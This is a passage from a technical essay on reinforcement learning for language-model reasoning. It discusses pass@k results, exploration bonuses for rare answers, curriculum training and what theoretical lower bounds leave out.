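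Training almost doubles the smaller model's success on a single attempt, but the advantage disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues described. This doesn't prove that the two models can solve the same problems, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The base model may also guess correctly more often than the trained model because its answers are more varied, with 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts compared with 8.0.

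The hybrid's results complicate the claim that training only makes existing solutions more likely. With 256 attempts, the smaller hybrid beats the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole response gives no such gain. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own results at 256 attempts suggest. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain because the confidence interval for that lead includes zero. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that training creates reasoning the base model couldn't produce.

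They also tested a literal version of the sharpening explanation, using a sampling method that favours whole responses the base model already considers likely. On an easier set of 500 problems, this recovered 18% to 27% of the benefit of training. On the AIME problems, it was no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the benefit. The trained model also writes "Wait" often and has learned where to do so, but using a rule to insert the word at fixed kinds of places reduced the success rate from 10.0% to 4.5%.

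### Keeping the search broad

Training can also narrow the search on problems the model hasn't solved yet. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares the responses a model produces during training with the same number of samples from the base model. The model being trained solved new problems faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of the training problems.

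As the model settled on particular answers to problems it had solved, its answers to unsolved problems also became less varied. This wouldn't happen if the problems were independent, because a problem without a right response produces no update, and the model would keep answering it exactly as the base model does. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so progress on one prompt can harm the search for a right response to another. Wang and colleagues found a related effect in their path-finding problem, where the variety of paths kept shrinking even after the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some variety but reduced accuracy.

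Song and colleagues encourage variety with a bonus for rare final answers. Counting whole responses would be hopeless, but the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even in a large number of samples. If a model has already given answer a to a problem n times, the bonus is

min{ 1, 1/√n }.

This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results. The verdict on an answer doesn't change, so repeating a wrong answer gives no new information about that problem. A revised version of the bonus subtracts a constant. If the constant is 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once the model has given the same answer more than four times. Another version penalizes repeated answers within a batch. Both versions did better than GRPO on nearly all measures in tests with Llama and Qwen models, with up to 32 attempts per problem.

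If the right answer is a number between 0 and 999, a model can find it by trying every possibility, without working out a solution or learning any mathematics. This doesn't work when the task is to write a proof, because there is no short list of answers to search.

### What the theory leaves out

As of late 2026, language models can solve research-level problems in mathematics, including some that had been open for decades. The exponential lower bounds don't imply this success or rule it out, because they apply to a learner that has no reason to prefer one leaf to another and that learns nothing about other leaves when it fails. Pretraining makes a language model much more likely to produce some responses than others, and training on one problem can improve its chances of solving others.

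Tasks of graded difficulty show how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.9. It completes a 100-step problem about once in 38,000 attempts, but it completes a 20-step problem 12% of the time, so it receives plenty of rewards there. If training on the shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 0.99, and the improvement carries over, it will complete the 100-step problem 37% of the time. The tree has no shorter problems that could help an agent learn the way to the hidden reward.

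*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the weakness of standard training is its lack of such intermediate steps, because the model earns no reward on the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. Partial credit can also supply the missing reward, but Fu and colleagues needed a reference solution to assign it, and open problems don't have one.

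We also cannot use the theory to predict whether outcome rewards will be enough for a particular hard problem. That depends on the base model's probability of solving it, which is hard to measure when it is small. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be fairly confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about one in 3,300. The true chance could be one in 5,000, which is well within reach of training, or one in 10^470.
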